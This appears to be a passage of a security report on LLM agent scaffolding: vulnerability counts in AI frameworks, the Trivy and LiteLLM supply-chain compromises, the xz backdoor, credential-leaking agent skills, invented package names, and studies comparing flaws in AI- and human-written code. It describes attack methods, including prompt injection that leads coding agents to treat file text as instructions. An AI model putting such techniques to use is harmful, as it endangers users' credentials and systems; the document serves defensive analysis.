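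*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller share. It draws on 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components eligible for rewards on an AI bug bounty platform. Five researchers worked out how an attack on each flaw would proceed, and judged 2,772 to be unrelated to language models, even though they were in AI software. The remaining 116 make up the dataset, LiLCVE. In 41 of them, an attack has to go through a model. The other 75 are in systems that use a model, but an attacker can exploit them without it.

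The 41 are only 1.4% of the original records, compared with 37.1% in the earlier study. Most of the gap is probably because Shen and colleagues looked only at agent applications, whereas the 230 components include libraries for all sorts of machine learning. Among the 116 flaws in LiLCVE, the share is 35%, surprisingly close to 37.1%. However, the two studies use different definitions. Shen and colleagues would count a flaw in how an agent loads a document even if the model plays no part in the attack, but Ma and colleagues would not.

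The flaws that need a model seem to be more severe. Ma and colleagues rate 51.2% of these 41 flaws as critical. In their abstract, they report that this is 15.5 points higher than for flaws in AI systems that don't need the model, but in the body of the paper they give an average difference of 28.8 points. With either figure, it is fairly believable that the flaws that need a model are more severe, because 20 of the 41 involve running code or expressions that a model generated, and flaws that let an attacker run code nearly always get high severity scores.

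The flaws seem to be familiar kinds of coding error, though the model gives attackers another way to reach them. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) examined 295 GitHub advisories that mentioned language models or related software, published between January 2025 and January 2026. They found no weakness type peculiar to language models. The most common were code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialization, much as they might be in any collection of web software. Of the 100 advisories they read closely, 20 involved a model with more permission or autonomy than was safe, and 18 involved prompt injection.

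The studies suggest that most flaws in scaffolding are ordinary, but that a sizeable and rather dangerous minority arise because developers treat model output as safe. A company could fix the ordinary flaws with the practices that NIST recommends for all source code. To fix the others, it also has to apply NVIDIA's rule about generated code to everything else its model produces.

### What a closer search finds

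The three studies count previously reported flaws. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) describes an auditing system, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that searched for new ones in five open-source coding agents: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. Each has more than 24,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity. The system identified 70 possible routes to a security failure and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities by triggering them in a running copy of the agent. Human experts then reviewed the results.

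Twelve of the 44 flaws have received CVE numbers so far. Two of these let an agent read or change files outside its assigned folder. In several others, an agent treated text in a project's files as instructions. One is an unencrypted login step, which is unrelated to the model's behaviour.

Lv and colleagues also tested their system on 20 known flaws in OpenClaw, and it found 15. Claude Opus 4.6 alone found none in one attempt and two in each of two others. Their system used the same model, so most of the improvement must have come from the software around it, which is a small point in favour of good scaffolding.

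Lv and colleagues compared their system with Agent Audit, a scanner built by Zhang and colleagues. On Langflow, Agent Audit found no vulnerabilities that held up under inspection, while the new system found 11. On Aider, Agent Audit found three and the new system found eight. Lv and colleagues had an interest in the result, but it is plausible because a scanner that examines code without running it can easily miss failures that depend on several components. If the shop required its scaffolding to pass an automated scan, a clean result from a scanner that misses such failures would be poor evidence that the scaffolding was trustworthy.

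### Repairs that didn't hold

Engineers can repair scaffolding after release, unlike code that a model writes at run time, and they often do so quickly. Shen and colleagues found that when developers acted on a flaw, half of the repairs arrived within 11 days.

Developers took no action on 62 of the 221 flaws, and attackers could still exploit another 43 after an attempted repair, leaving 47.5% without a proper remedy. Another 12 repairs worked only if users configured the software correctly.

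Some repairs failed because of the type of fix developers chose. Developers responded to 93 flaws by filtering inputs or outputs, and to only two by isolating the dangerous function. Of the 43 failed repairs, 24 relied on filters that attackers could get around. Model output that went straight to a tool was also involved in 24 of the 43, though not necessarily the same 24.

LangChain's PALChain component solved reasoning and arithmetic problems by having a model write Python and then running it. After a researcher reported the danger, the developers blocked certain operations. Researchers found a way around the restrictions, so the developers blocked more operations, but the new restrictions were bypassed too. Eventually the developers moved the component to a package labelled experimental. PandasAI's filters had failed in much the same way.

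Some maintainers think they can't fix this kind of problem and shouldn't be expected to. LlamaIndex, another framework, has a feature that turns questions into database queries, and a CVE covers the risk that an attacker will make the model write a destructive query. Its maintainers replied that "There will ALWAYS be exploits when you have something like text to SQL", and that developers must use the feature safely. A Langflow developer, discussing a 2024 flaw, argued that even a sandbox wouldn't be enough and that administrators shouldn't let clients run code at all.

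The LlamaIndex maintainers' answer is reasonable, because they can't know that the shop's agent should see only customer 8812's charges, and the shop can restrict its database account accordingly. But their answer is less reassuring if the shop chose a framework because it expected the framework to handle security.

LlamaIndex fixed a later flaw more successfully. Model-written queries could create files through the database, so the project used the database's own permission system to block this while still allowing normal reading. An AI repair agent that Ma and colleagues tested on the same flaw tried to block dangerous words instead, but its filter also rejected harmless queries containing those words.

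Across 20 combinations of agents and models, AI tools correctly repaired an average of 25.8% of the flaws in LiLCVE that depend on a model, about 11 percentage points less than for the other flaws. The models ranged from GPT-4o to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the strongest current ones would probably do better. Human developers also had to change more lines to fix these flaws, a median of 43 compared with 14 for the others. Being able to release a fix is therefore an advantage of scaffolding, but a smaller one when the software is meant to act on whatever a model produces.

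### What CVE counts can't show

CVE counts can't show whether scaffolding is less secure than other code, or whether one framework is less secure than another.

CVEs alone don't give a rate of flaws per line of code. Lv and colleagues do report how much code they audited. Aider had eight confirmed flaws in about 38,000 lines, or one per 4,800, and Roo-Code had ten in about 386,000, or one per 38,600. Aider's rate is about eight times higher, but this may partly reflect what the audit could detect. Their system finds only flaws of the types it searches for, along routes it identifies, and a larger program may have more code that it never reaches. For most CVEs, nobody reports how much code was audited.

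The number of reported flaws also rises as more people look for them. The complete audit of all five coding agents ran for about three hours and twenty minutes and found 44 existing vulnerabilities. Money also affects how much attention a framework gets. LangChain paid Cyata's researcher $4,000 for the flaw in its core library, when the most it had previously paid for a report was $125. Langflow's bad year may partly reflect the number of people who began examining it after March, although that wouldn't reduce the harm to a company whose keys were stolen.

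Other flaws never get a CVE number. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes vulnerabilities that the researcher Aonan Guan found in three AI tools for GitHub, including Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review. All three companies paid him but didn't issue CVEs or public advisories. Under LlamaIndex's policy, flaws in generated SQL generally don't qualify for a CVE. Two projects with identical behaviour could therefore have different CVE totals because their maintainers disagree about what counts as a flaw.

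The records rarely identify who wrote the faulty code, which is their most important limitation for choosing between human and AI authors. The entry for Langflow's March flaw lists the affected versions, the type of weakness and the severity, but has no field for the author. Its field for how the flaw was discovered contains only "UNKNOWN". The Vibe Security Radar therefore has to reconstruct authorship from project histories. LangChain's missing step dates from about mid-2023, before coding agents were common, so a person probably left it out.

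A clean record can be just as uninformative. The programming language PHP has been in use since 1995 and runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Five days later, attackers had exploited a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

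Few programs have had more users or more attention from attackers than PHP, yet human reviewers missed two critical flaws that researchers later found with AI's help. The faulty lines may be newer than PHP itself. The shop's hand-written database connection module has had almost no attention, and it has no CVEs, perhaps only because nobody has audited it.

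## Attacks through dependencies and build tools

The shop's engineers wrote the database connection module themselves, but they wrote very little of the other software that runs alongside the password. Suppose they built the support agent on a framework and added LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets programs call models from many companies in the same way. Both depend on other packages, which depend on still others. An installer downloads them all from PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. The engineers may never have looked at any beyond the two they chose, but every package can run code with the scaffolding's privileges.

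Nearly anyone can publish a package on PyPI or its JavaScript counterpart, npm. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) notes that registering a package takes only an email address and that neither registry reviews first uploads.

A build system then turns all this into a working agent. It fetches the packages, runs the tests, scans for known flaws and uses its own credentials to publish the result. An attacker who controls one of its tools can change the finished agent without touching the shop's source code. Later the shop may install skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that extend an agent and often come from strangers. Presumably a developer wrote or approved each of these pieces, but the shop has usually never met that developer.

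### How an attack on Trivy reached LiteLLM

Trivy is an open-source tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. Many projects run it automatically in build systems that also hold their credentials. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's own build automation and took a privileged access token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Trivy's team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some, so the attackers still had access.

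On 19 March they used it to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, through the project's own release automation. They also used it to tamper with trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service. Projects usually request such a component by a version tag, which is a label that points to one commit. Someone with enough access can point the label at a different commit. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags, so a project that had requested the same version for a year began running their code without changing anything.

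That code collected passwords and keys, then ran the real scan, so the build seemed to finish normally. The attackers had also copied the original author's name, email address, dates and message onto each false commit, so anyone who checked the history would have found an honest developer's name. One of the few clues was that the false commits lacked the GitHub signature the originals had.

Trivy's team contained the attack after about three hours, but the attackers got back in. On 22 March they put two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a registry of ready-to-run software. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned that anyone who had downloaded the affected versions between 19 and 23 March might have lost credentials. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that during the same days the attackers compromised the build components of KICS, a Checkmarx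 scanner, and released a worm that spread through npm packages.

LiteLLM was compromised next. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, trace the compromise to the Trivy scanner in their build system and list three contributing causes. The build system didn't restrict Trivy to a known version, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held the credentials for publishing LiteLLM as fixed values that a compromised scanner could read.

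On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. They never changed LiteLLM's source repository, so a reviewer who read every line there would have found nothing wrong.

Whether the shop installed one of these versions could have depended on a single line in its list of packages:

```text
litellm            # whichever version is newest at build time
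litellm==1.82.6    # this version and no other
```

With the first line, a build at 11:00 UTC that day would probably have installed 1.82.8, which searched for database passwords and other secrets. The second line "pins" the version and would have kept the shop safe. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) adds that developers who had not installed LiteLLM themselves could have received it through an agent framework that didn't pin it. The official LiteLLM Docker image was unaffected because it pins its packages.

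LiteLLM's maintainers say the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes. Integrity360 dates the discovery to 11:48 UTC, more than an hour after the first upload, which doesn't fit well with the maintainers' account. The maintainers tell anyone who installed or upgraded LiteLLM before 16:00 that they may be affected.

Nobody has a firm count of the victims. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack reached 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). The estimate is of exposure, although the title says "impacted", and CloudSEK said the figures needed independent verification. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) gives a figure of more than 1,000 organisations compromised by the group TeamPCP across its supply-chain attacks. Australian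 police charged two alleged members in August.

After March, LiteLLM's maintainers separated the steps of their build, began replacing fixed credentials with short-lived ones, and started signing their Docker images. But on 21 October 2026, their release pipeline published another malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces this to an internal key that ended up in a public repository in May and led to the theft of three GitHub tokens.

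*LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen tokens both to push the malicious packages and to approve them. Requiring a second account to approve each release doesn't help much if a thief can use that account too. A Microsoft analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), found that the release stole credentials through a hook that runs when Python starts. A program could therefore trigger the theft without using LiteLLM.

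### An unchecked owner and careless skills

A flaw in a build tool can also let outsiders tamper with an agent. AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore, its service for hosting agents, used Amazon's S3 storage service during builds but didn't verify who owned the storage. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026), an outsider might have been able to inject code into a customer's build and have it run in the hosted agent. AWS added an ownership check in version 0.1.13. The bulletin mentions no actual attacks, but a customer who had reviewed all of its own code could still have deployed code injected by an outsider.

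Users deliberately install skills written by strangers, so an attacker doesn't need to break into anything. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a large marketplace. They searched the skills' text and code for risky handling of credentials and found 3,156 candidates. They ran these in sandboxes with fake credentials, sometimes adding a prompt injection, and three researchers reviewed the 1,427 that behaved suspiciously.

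In the sample, 520 skills (3.1%) were confirmed to leak credentials. Of these, 83 were malicious and 437 were careless. The sample covered a tenth of the marketplace, so the full marketplace probably held around 830 such malicious skills. The true number may be higher, since the search could miss credentials that a program passed through several variables.

The most common fault was that developers had left in debugging statements that print tokens or settings. These made up 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the careless skills. In an ordinary program, the printed text might appear only on the developer's own screen, but an agent's scaffolding passes it to the model. If the shop installed a parcel-tracking skill that printed all its settings, the database password could end up in the conversation, where a customer might get it just by asking, even though the scaffolding kept it from the model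 at every other step. The skill could read the password because skills typically inherit all the privileges of the program that runs them.

In 16 of the 520 skills, the leak came from the written instructions alone, so rules about who may write code don't cover those leaks.

Chen and colleagues also found credentials written directly into 107 skills, and commit messages showed signs of AI assistance in about 72% of these cases. They conclude that coding tools may be spreading insecure habits. That could be true, but they don't report how many of the other skills had AI assistance. If models helped write 72% of all skills, the figure would be no evidence that models make this mistake more often than people.

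SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with hardcoded credentials. But the credentials often remained in other people's copies of the projects, and the researchers found more than 50 such copies.

### A hostile maintainer and a hostile compiler

Unlike TeamPCP, which had to steal its access, the attacker behind the xz backdoor earned it by contributing to the project. XZ Utils is a compression library that many Linux systems include, and for years one volunteer maintained it. In October 2021 a contributor who used the name Jia Tan began sending in changes. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) uses the project's commits, messages and GitHub records to reconstruct what followed. Jia Tan mostly contributed code in 2022, and in 2023 took over much of the routine work, such as translations and the build system. Other accounts, probably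 fake, put pressure on the maintainer. Jia Tan could write directly to the repository from 2022 but didn't use that access for anything malicious until 2024.

Two releases in early 2024 then contained a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key into servers running the affected software. Both were "created and signed by Jia Tan", according to the original maintainer's statement, Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024). Eight commits had added the malicious files, disguised as test data, to the public repository. The code that activated them was only in the release files, which Jia Tan had assembled separately. A Microsoft developer found the backdoor in March 2024, partly by luck, after noticing that remote logins were using too much processor time.

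Jia Tan had a record of more than two years of useful work, which is better evidence than most companies have about the people who write their dependencies. The record was still misleading, because the attacker had built it to deceive people.

The obvious precaution is to read the code rather than trust its author. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in a 1984 lecture why this isn't enough. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described an attack through a compiler in stages:

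1. He changed a compiler so that, whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a secret password that would admit him as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this.
2. He added a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiled a new copy of itself, it put both changes into the copy.
3. He compiled this version once and deleted both changes from the source.

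From then on, the source code for the login program and the compiler was clean, but every new compiler still contained the attack. He concluded that you can't trust code you didn't entirely create yourself, and that no amount of checking the source will protect you.

Taken literally, this would rule out almost all software, including anything the shop's engineers write by hand, since they didn't write their own compiler or Python interpreter. The narrower, practical lesson is that a review covers only the text someone read, and the code may have changed between that text and the running program. That happened with xz and with LiteLLM in March, by much simpler means than a doctored compiler. LiteLLM's maintainers afterwards compared older published packages with the matching source and found no differences. The same check would have exposed the March releases. Necula's proof-carrying code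 deals with more of the problem because the recipient checks the compiled instructions directly, but the recipient still has to trust whatever compiled the checker.

Thompson suggested in his subtitle that "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software." Some officials still tend to agree. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a government meeting on supply-chain security in July 2025 stressed the importance of knowing who had developed and supplied a piece of software. Trusting authors this way is reasonable, but it depends on facts about particular people, such as who employs them and whether anyone has met them. Knowing only that a contributor was human would not have helped the xz maintainer.

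### Packages that models invent

Models bring a risk of their own because they sometimes tell a developer to install a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register the name, a tactic called slopsquatting, and wait for someone to follow the advice. Priya's coding model might import a plausible-sounding but nonexistent SQL parser into the query checker. If an attacker had already registered the name, her installer would fetch the attacker's code.

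The best-known figure for how often models invent package names is now old, since it comes from models dating from 2023 and 2024. *PackMonitor* (2026) recounts that a 2025 study of 16 such models found that 19.7% of the packages they recommended did not exist, with 205,474 distinct invented names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

Churilov put the same programming questions to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist, and the open model from DeepSeek did no worse than the rest. Earlier versions of the paper reported higher rates, partly because they used outdated package lists and partly because they counted correct import names as invented when those names differed from the package's. For the final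 version, Churilov checked every name against the live registries.

The five models have since had stronger successors. Agents that can look up a package before recommending it may also do considerably better, but Churilov didn't test them. Small models that people run on their own computers do worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in four programming languages and reports that the smallest DeepSeek model invented 39.2% of its packages. Moving to a larger model in the same family cut the rate by 16 to 21 percentage points. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), another test of local models, flagged 21.7% of package names as invented, but half of those existed and only had suspicious-looking records.

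Attackers seem to have made little use of invented package names so far. Of the 2,282 in Churilov's data, 25 were registered within about six months. One of those packages carried malware, and npm removed it. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and some owners may be researchers who registered names to keep attackers away. The risk still deserves attention because all five models invented the same 104 names, so one registration could catch customers of several companies. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

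People make a similar mistake when they mistype a package's name, and attackers have registered misspellings for years. A list of approved packages stops both errors. It is especially useful for run-time code, because when a model installs a package mid-conversation, there is no colleague who might notice the odd name.

### What signatures and build records prove

A developer signs a file with a private key that nobody else should have. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file hasn't changed since someone with the private key signed it. Provenance is a record of where a piece of software came from and how it was built. The main standard for such records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which aims to give users confidence that the code they run is the code that somebody reviewed and scanned.

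That is the link that Thompson's attack and the March release of LiteLLM broke, so the records are valuable, but they don't establish that the code is safe. SLSA explicitly excludes code quality and whether the producer is malicious. A rating also covers only one build, so a package can earn a high level while its dependencies have none. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* explains that requiring the same level for every dependency would stop anyone from making progress until the earliest suppliers had finished.

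The recent attacks show the difference. The table assumes that each project issued signatures or build records and that its users required them, which was often untrue.

| Attack | What a check of origin would have found |
|---|---|
| Trivy's moved tags | No signature on the false commits |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | No record from the official build system, which the attackers bypassed |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Probably a genuine record, since the official pipeline published the release |
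| xz | A genuine signature from a real maintainer, but no record of a build from the public source alone |
| A package under an invented name | A genuine signature from the attacker, if the attacker bothered to add one |

Checks of origin work well against an outsider who slips something in after review, but they do little against someone who controls the official process or was part of it all along. They also don't record whether a person or a model wrote the code. The false names on Trivy's commits show that an unsigned author field is weak evidence of who wrote them.

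### What the attacks imply for the three positions

Trivy could read LiteLLM's publishing credentials because it ran inside LiteLLM's build system. A scanner needs to read the code it scans, but it doesn't need permission to publish releases. If the maintainers had applied least privilege, the malicious scanner would have had no credentials to publish with. This supports a single trust model that confines all code. It gives less support to one that reviews all code equally, since a team can't reread every package at each update, and reading LiteLLM's repository in March would not have helped.

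A defender of role-based trust could fairly answer that these projects failed at review, and that the principle is sound where code is properly reviewed. Aqua Security's commercial product supports this. It incorporates changes from the open-source Trivy after a delay and a security review, and the company says it never received the malicious version. But by this argument, the shop should trust only the parts of its scaffolding that have had such a review, and most of its dependencies haven't. The attacks give no reason to relax the limits on run-time code.

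These attacks give the least support to trusting code because of who wrote it. Jia Tan passed as a helpful volunteer, and TeamPCP used the names of honest developers. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, which justifies an extra check on their recommendations, though the same check also catches human typing errors. The attacks aren't evidence either way on whether models write more flawed code than people do, because the people who wrote the malicious code in Trivy, LiteLLM and xz meant it to do harm.

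## Is AI-written code less secure than human-written code?

Stricter rules for merged AI code are easiest to defend if models accidentally introduce more security flaws than people do. The most direct test is to have both write the same functions. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, started with 787,562 functions that people had written in Python, Java and C for about 34,000 GitHub projects. They gave three models each function's description and opening line, which states the function's name and inputs, and each model wrote its own version.

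The researchers then ran the same security scanner, Semgrep, on every version. Semgrep searches code for patterns that often indicate a weakness, without running the code. In Python, it flagged 5.55% of the 285,249 human functions and 8.02% of GPT's versions. The gap was wider in Java, where it flagged about 3.0% of the human functions and 8.2% of GPT's.

| Functions with at least one security finding | People | GPT | DeepSeek | Qwen |
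|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.55% | 8.02% | 8.02% | 5.72% |
| Java | 3.00% | 8.18% | 19.56% | 6.14% |
| C | 8.90% | 9.38% | 9.11% | 6.72% |

Many of the extra findings in Python involve command injection, where text from outside can become part of a command that the operating system runs. Semgrep found 13,419 instances in GPT's code and 2,243 in human-written code. In DeepSeek's Java code, 62% of the findings involve writing sensitive information to logs or leaving debugging features switched on.

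The results for C were different. GPT's code had slightly more functions with findings than human code, but human code had far more high-severity findings (13,565, against 5,941 for GPT). C programmers must manage memory by hand, and half of all the findings in human C code were buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the space it has set aside. The models produced fewer of these, but GPT and DeepSeek produced more command injection flaws and race conditions than people did. Qwen's rate in C was low partly because 16% of its outputs were empty or too malformed for the scanner to examine.

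### Shorter functions, older models and scanner warnings

GPT's C functions average 14.5 lines and human-written ones 26.4, which accounts for much of the difference in high-severity findings. Per thousand lines, the human-written C had roughly 1.8 high-severity findings and GPT's had 1.5. In Python, adjusting for length has the opposite effect. The human-written code had about 7 findings of any severity per thousand lines, and GPT's had about 21.

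Counting by function is fairer if the short version does the same job as the long one, but the short version may do less. Improta and colleagues think the models leave out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. They didn't test whether any of the functions worked, because most have no tests. A function that omits a feature can't have a flaw in that feature, so some of GPT's C code may look safer only because it does less.

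The findings are also warnings, not confirmed flaws. Improta and colleagues argue that false alarms mostly cancel out because the same scanner examined all the code. Their argument holds only if warnings are equally likely to be false for human and model code, and they acknowledge that an author's style can affect this. The comparison also depends on which warnings are counted. Just over half of the findings in human Python code were of one type, a missing check for unusual conditions, and Semgrep rates nearly all of those as merely informational. Without them, the models would look worse by comparison.

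"GPT" in the table is gpt-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, for Python and Java, and the newer gpt-oss-20B for C. When the researchers had gpt-oss-20B redo 1,000 Python tasks and 1,000 Java tasks, it produced fewer vulnerable functions than gpt-3.5-turbo in both languages. The table therefore probably overstates how often a newer OpenAI model would make these mistakes.

The study includes one much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. The researchers gave it 600 tasks, 200 each in Python, Java and C. Its functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and about four fifths as long in C, so it seemed to leave out less.

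| 600 selected tasks | People: any finding | Opus 4.8: any finding | People: high severity | Opus 4.8: high severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 15.5% | 28.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Java | 12.5% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| C | 40.0% | 46.5% | 15.0% | 14.0% |

The differences in Python are statistically significant. The overall difference in C is borderline, and the one in Java could easily be chance.

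These rates are much higher than the ones for all functions because the researchers chose tasks that tend to cause trouble. A task qualified only if at least two of the three older models had each produced three or more findings on it, counting ordinary defects as well as security ones, and those models had a type of problem in common. The human version didn't have to contain any problems. If Opus 4.8 shares any weaknesses with the older models, this selection puts it at a disadvantage compared with the human code. The researchers warn against applying the rates to ordinary tasks. The test shows that a strong 2026 model still writes code with injection weaknesses on tasks prone to them, but it doesn't show whether Opus 4.8's code is less secure than human code on ordinary tasks.

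### What happens to AI code in real projects

Teams that use a coding agent don't normally merge the first code the agent writes. To study the agent-written code they do merge, researchers have to find it. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace: the agents' own bot accounts, credits in commit messages, tags such as "(aider)" on developers' names, and agent configuration files such as `CLAUDE.md`.

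A manual check covered 495 examples. In the latest data, bot accounts correctly indicated an agent's work every time, credits in commit messages 90.5% of the time, and name tags 86.8% of the time. Configuration files were genuine signs of agent use in 92% of cases, but they don't show which commits the agent wrote.

Each kind of trace misses many AI commits. The researchers found 850,157 Claude Code commits in data up to late 2025, but searching for the bot account alone would have found only 3.3% of them. They could identify only 843 commits by OpenAI's Codex, although another dataset attributes 814,522 pull requests to it. Projects often squash the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it, which erases the agent's name. The "human" commits in the census must therefore include a lot of AI code.

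Khosravani and Mockus then compared what happened to AI and human commits later. For one measure, whenever a person fixed a bug, the researchers checked who had made the previous commit to the same file, because that commit may have caused the bug. They then divided an agent's share of these previous commits by its share of all commits in the project. For Claude Code, the result was 0.33.

Suppose the shop's project has 1,000 commits, and Claude Code made 300 of them, or 30%. The engineers later fix 100 bugs. If authorship made no difference, Claude would have made the previous commit in about 30 of the 100 cases. A ratio of 0.33 means that it did so in only about 10:

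```text
share of human bug fixes that follow a Claude commit:   10 / 100  = 0.10
Claude's share of all commits:                         300 / 1000 = 0.30
ratio:                                                 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33
```

Chance would produce a ratio of 1, so Claude Code's 0.33 looks very good. OpenHands, an open-source agent, had 0.38, and Aider had 0.56.

The measure has a serious gap, though, because it counts only the bugs that people fix. Suppose Claude's commits in the shop's project caused 40 bugs, and the engineers told Claude to fix 30 of them. Only the other 10 would count, and the ratio would still be 0.33. This is plausible because developers evidently give Claude Code a lot of repair work. The messages on 55.4% of its commits contain words associated with fixing bugs, compared with 41.8% for human commits in the same projects.

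The previous commit to a file may also have had nothing to do with the bug. Khosravani and Mockus tested for this on 357 pairs of fixes and files by tracing the individual lines that had changed. The two methods agreed in 99% of cases on whether an agent or a person was responsible, so this problem seems small. Missing data is a bigger problem, because recent commits reach the archive late. The archive was missing 15–46% of commits made after the study period, so the last recorded commit to a file was often not the actual last one. They call these ratios the weakest of their evidence on quality.

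They also counted reverts, which are commits that undo earlier ones.

| Agent | Agent's commits reverted | Human commits reverted in the same projects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

Developers reverted OpenHands' changes about a third more often than changes written by people. The researchers suggest that this is because developers often use OpenHands to start new projects, where they try things and throw them away. That could be right, but then a low revert rate may also reflect the work developers gave an agent, such as small, safe jobs, rather than the quality of its code.

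Neither measure separates security flaws from other bugs. People revert a commit when something visibly breaks, and a security flaw usually breaks nothing. A query checker that lets through a dangerous `OR` still works for honest customers. Nobody reverted the LangChain code with the missing step for two and a half years. The census is decent evidence that teams don't regret merging Claude Code's commits more often than their own, but only weak evidence that those commits are secure.

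### Fixes for the same bugs

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) compared security flaws in code written by people and by a model, using more realistic tasks than isolated functions. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of problems that users reported in popular Python projects, each with the fix that the project's developers merged. Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote its own fix for each of about 21,000 problems. The researchers gave it the report and the files that the developers had changed, so it didn't have to work out which files to edit.

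A finding counted only if the fix had introduced it, at least two of three scanners flagged the same file, and one of the researchers inspected the code and judged the threat plausible. By this standard, Llama introduced 135 flaws and the developers introduced 12. Llama's flaws were spread over 131 problems, or 0.6% of the total.

In one case, a user asked for stronger password protection. Llama wrote a new scheme that was weaker than the project's existing one, and added a password check based on MD5, an obsolete method that lets attackers test guesses very quickly. A test of whether users could log in wouldn't have revealed these weaknesses.

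The gap is much smaller for a newer model. On the 2,294 problems in SWE-bench's test set, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano introduced three flaws, compared with two by the developers and nine by Llama. There is no real difference between three flaws and two, but counts this small could easily hide a moderate difference. GPT-5.4 nano is a small model that OpenAI sells for cheap, simple work, so its result is weak evidence about OpenAI's best.

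The researchers also examined fixes that four agent systems had already produced for the test set. AutoCodeRover introduced three security flaws, HoneyComb two and SWE-agent four. OpenHands introduced 44, but 35 of these came from three problems. For one of those problems, it produced a change of more than 500,000 lines, which a reviewer would surely have rejected without checking for security flaws.

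The main weakness of the comparison is that the developers' fixes are the versions that projects merged, after whatever review they had, while nobody had reviewed the models' fixes. Sajadi and colleagues left the models' fixes unreviewed because they wanted to measure the tools and not the people who check their output. Many of these fixes would never have been merged, since the four agent systems solved only 22–34% of the problems.

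The study's results also depend heavily on the scanner. Bandit reported 1,383 new findings in Llama's fixes and 1,055 in the developers', or about 1.3 times as many for Llama. CodeQL reported 62 and 41, a ratio of 1.5, and Semgrep reported 323 and 9, a ratio of 36. Improta and colleagues used Semgrep for all their security results. Their ratios are far smaller than 36, so Semgrep doesn't always exaggerate the gap, but a different scanner might well have given them a different answer.

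Reviewers let some flawed AI code through. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 security-related pull requests by coding agents. In 104 of them (15.4%), the agent's change added at least one Semgrep finding, and projects merged many of these flawed pull requests. More than a third of the findings were inefficient search patterns that an attacker could use to slow a program down, which is a fairly mild problem, but the next most common was command injection. The study had no comparable set of human pull requests, so we don't know whether people doing similar work would have done better.

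### Figures from companies that sell the remedy

Veracode, which sells tools that find and repair security flaws, tested 11 new models on 80 programming tasks for its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Each task gave the model an opportunity to introduce a known kind of weakness, and the model passed if its code avoided that weakness. The average pass rate across all the models Veracode has tested is 56%, almost the same as the 55% in its first report.

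The lack of progress is real for much of the field, although an average over more than a hundred old and new models would change slowly in any case. Veracode's press release on the results, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), reports that six of the 11 new models scored only 50–53%. GPT-5.5 did best at 68%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*. Models that reason before answering averaged 56%, and others 51%. Larger models did hardly any better than small ones.

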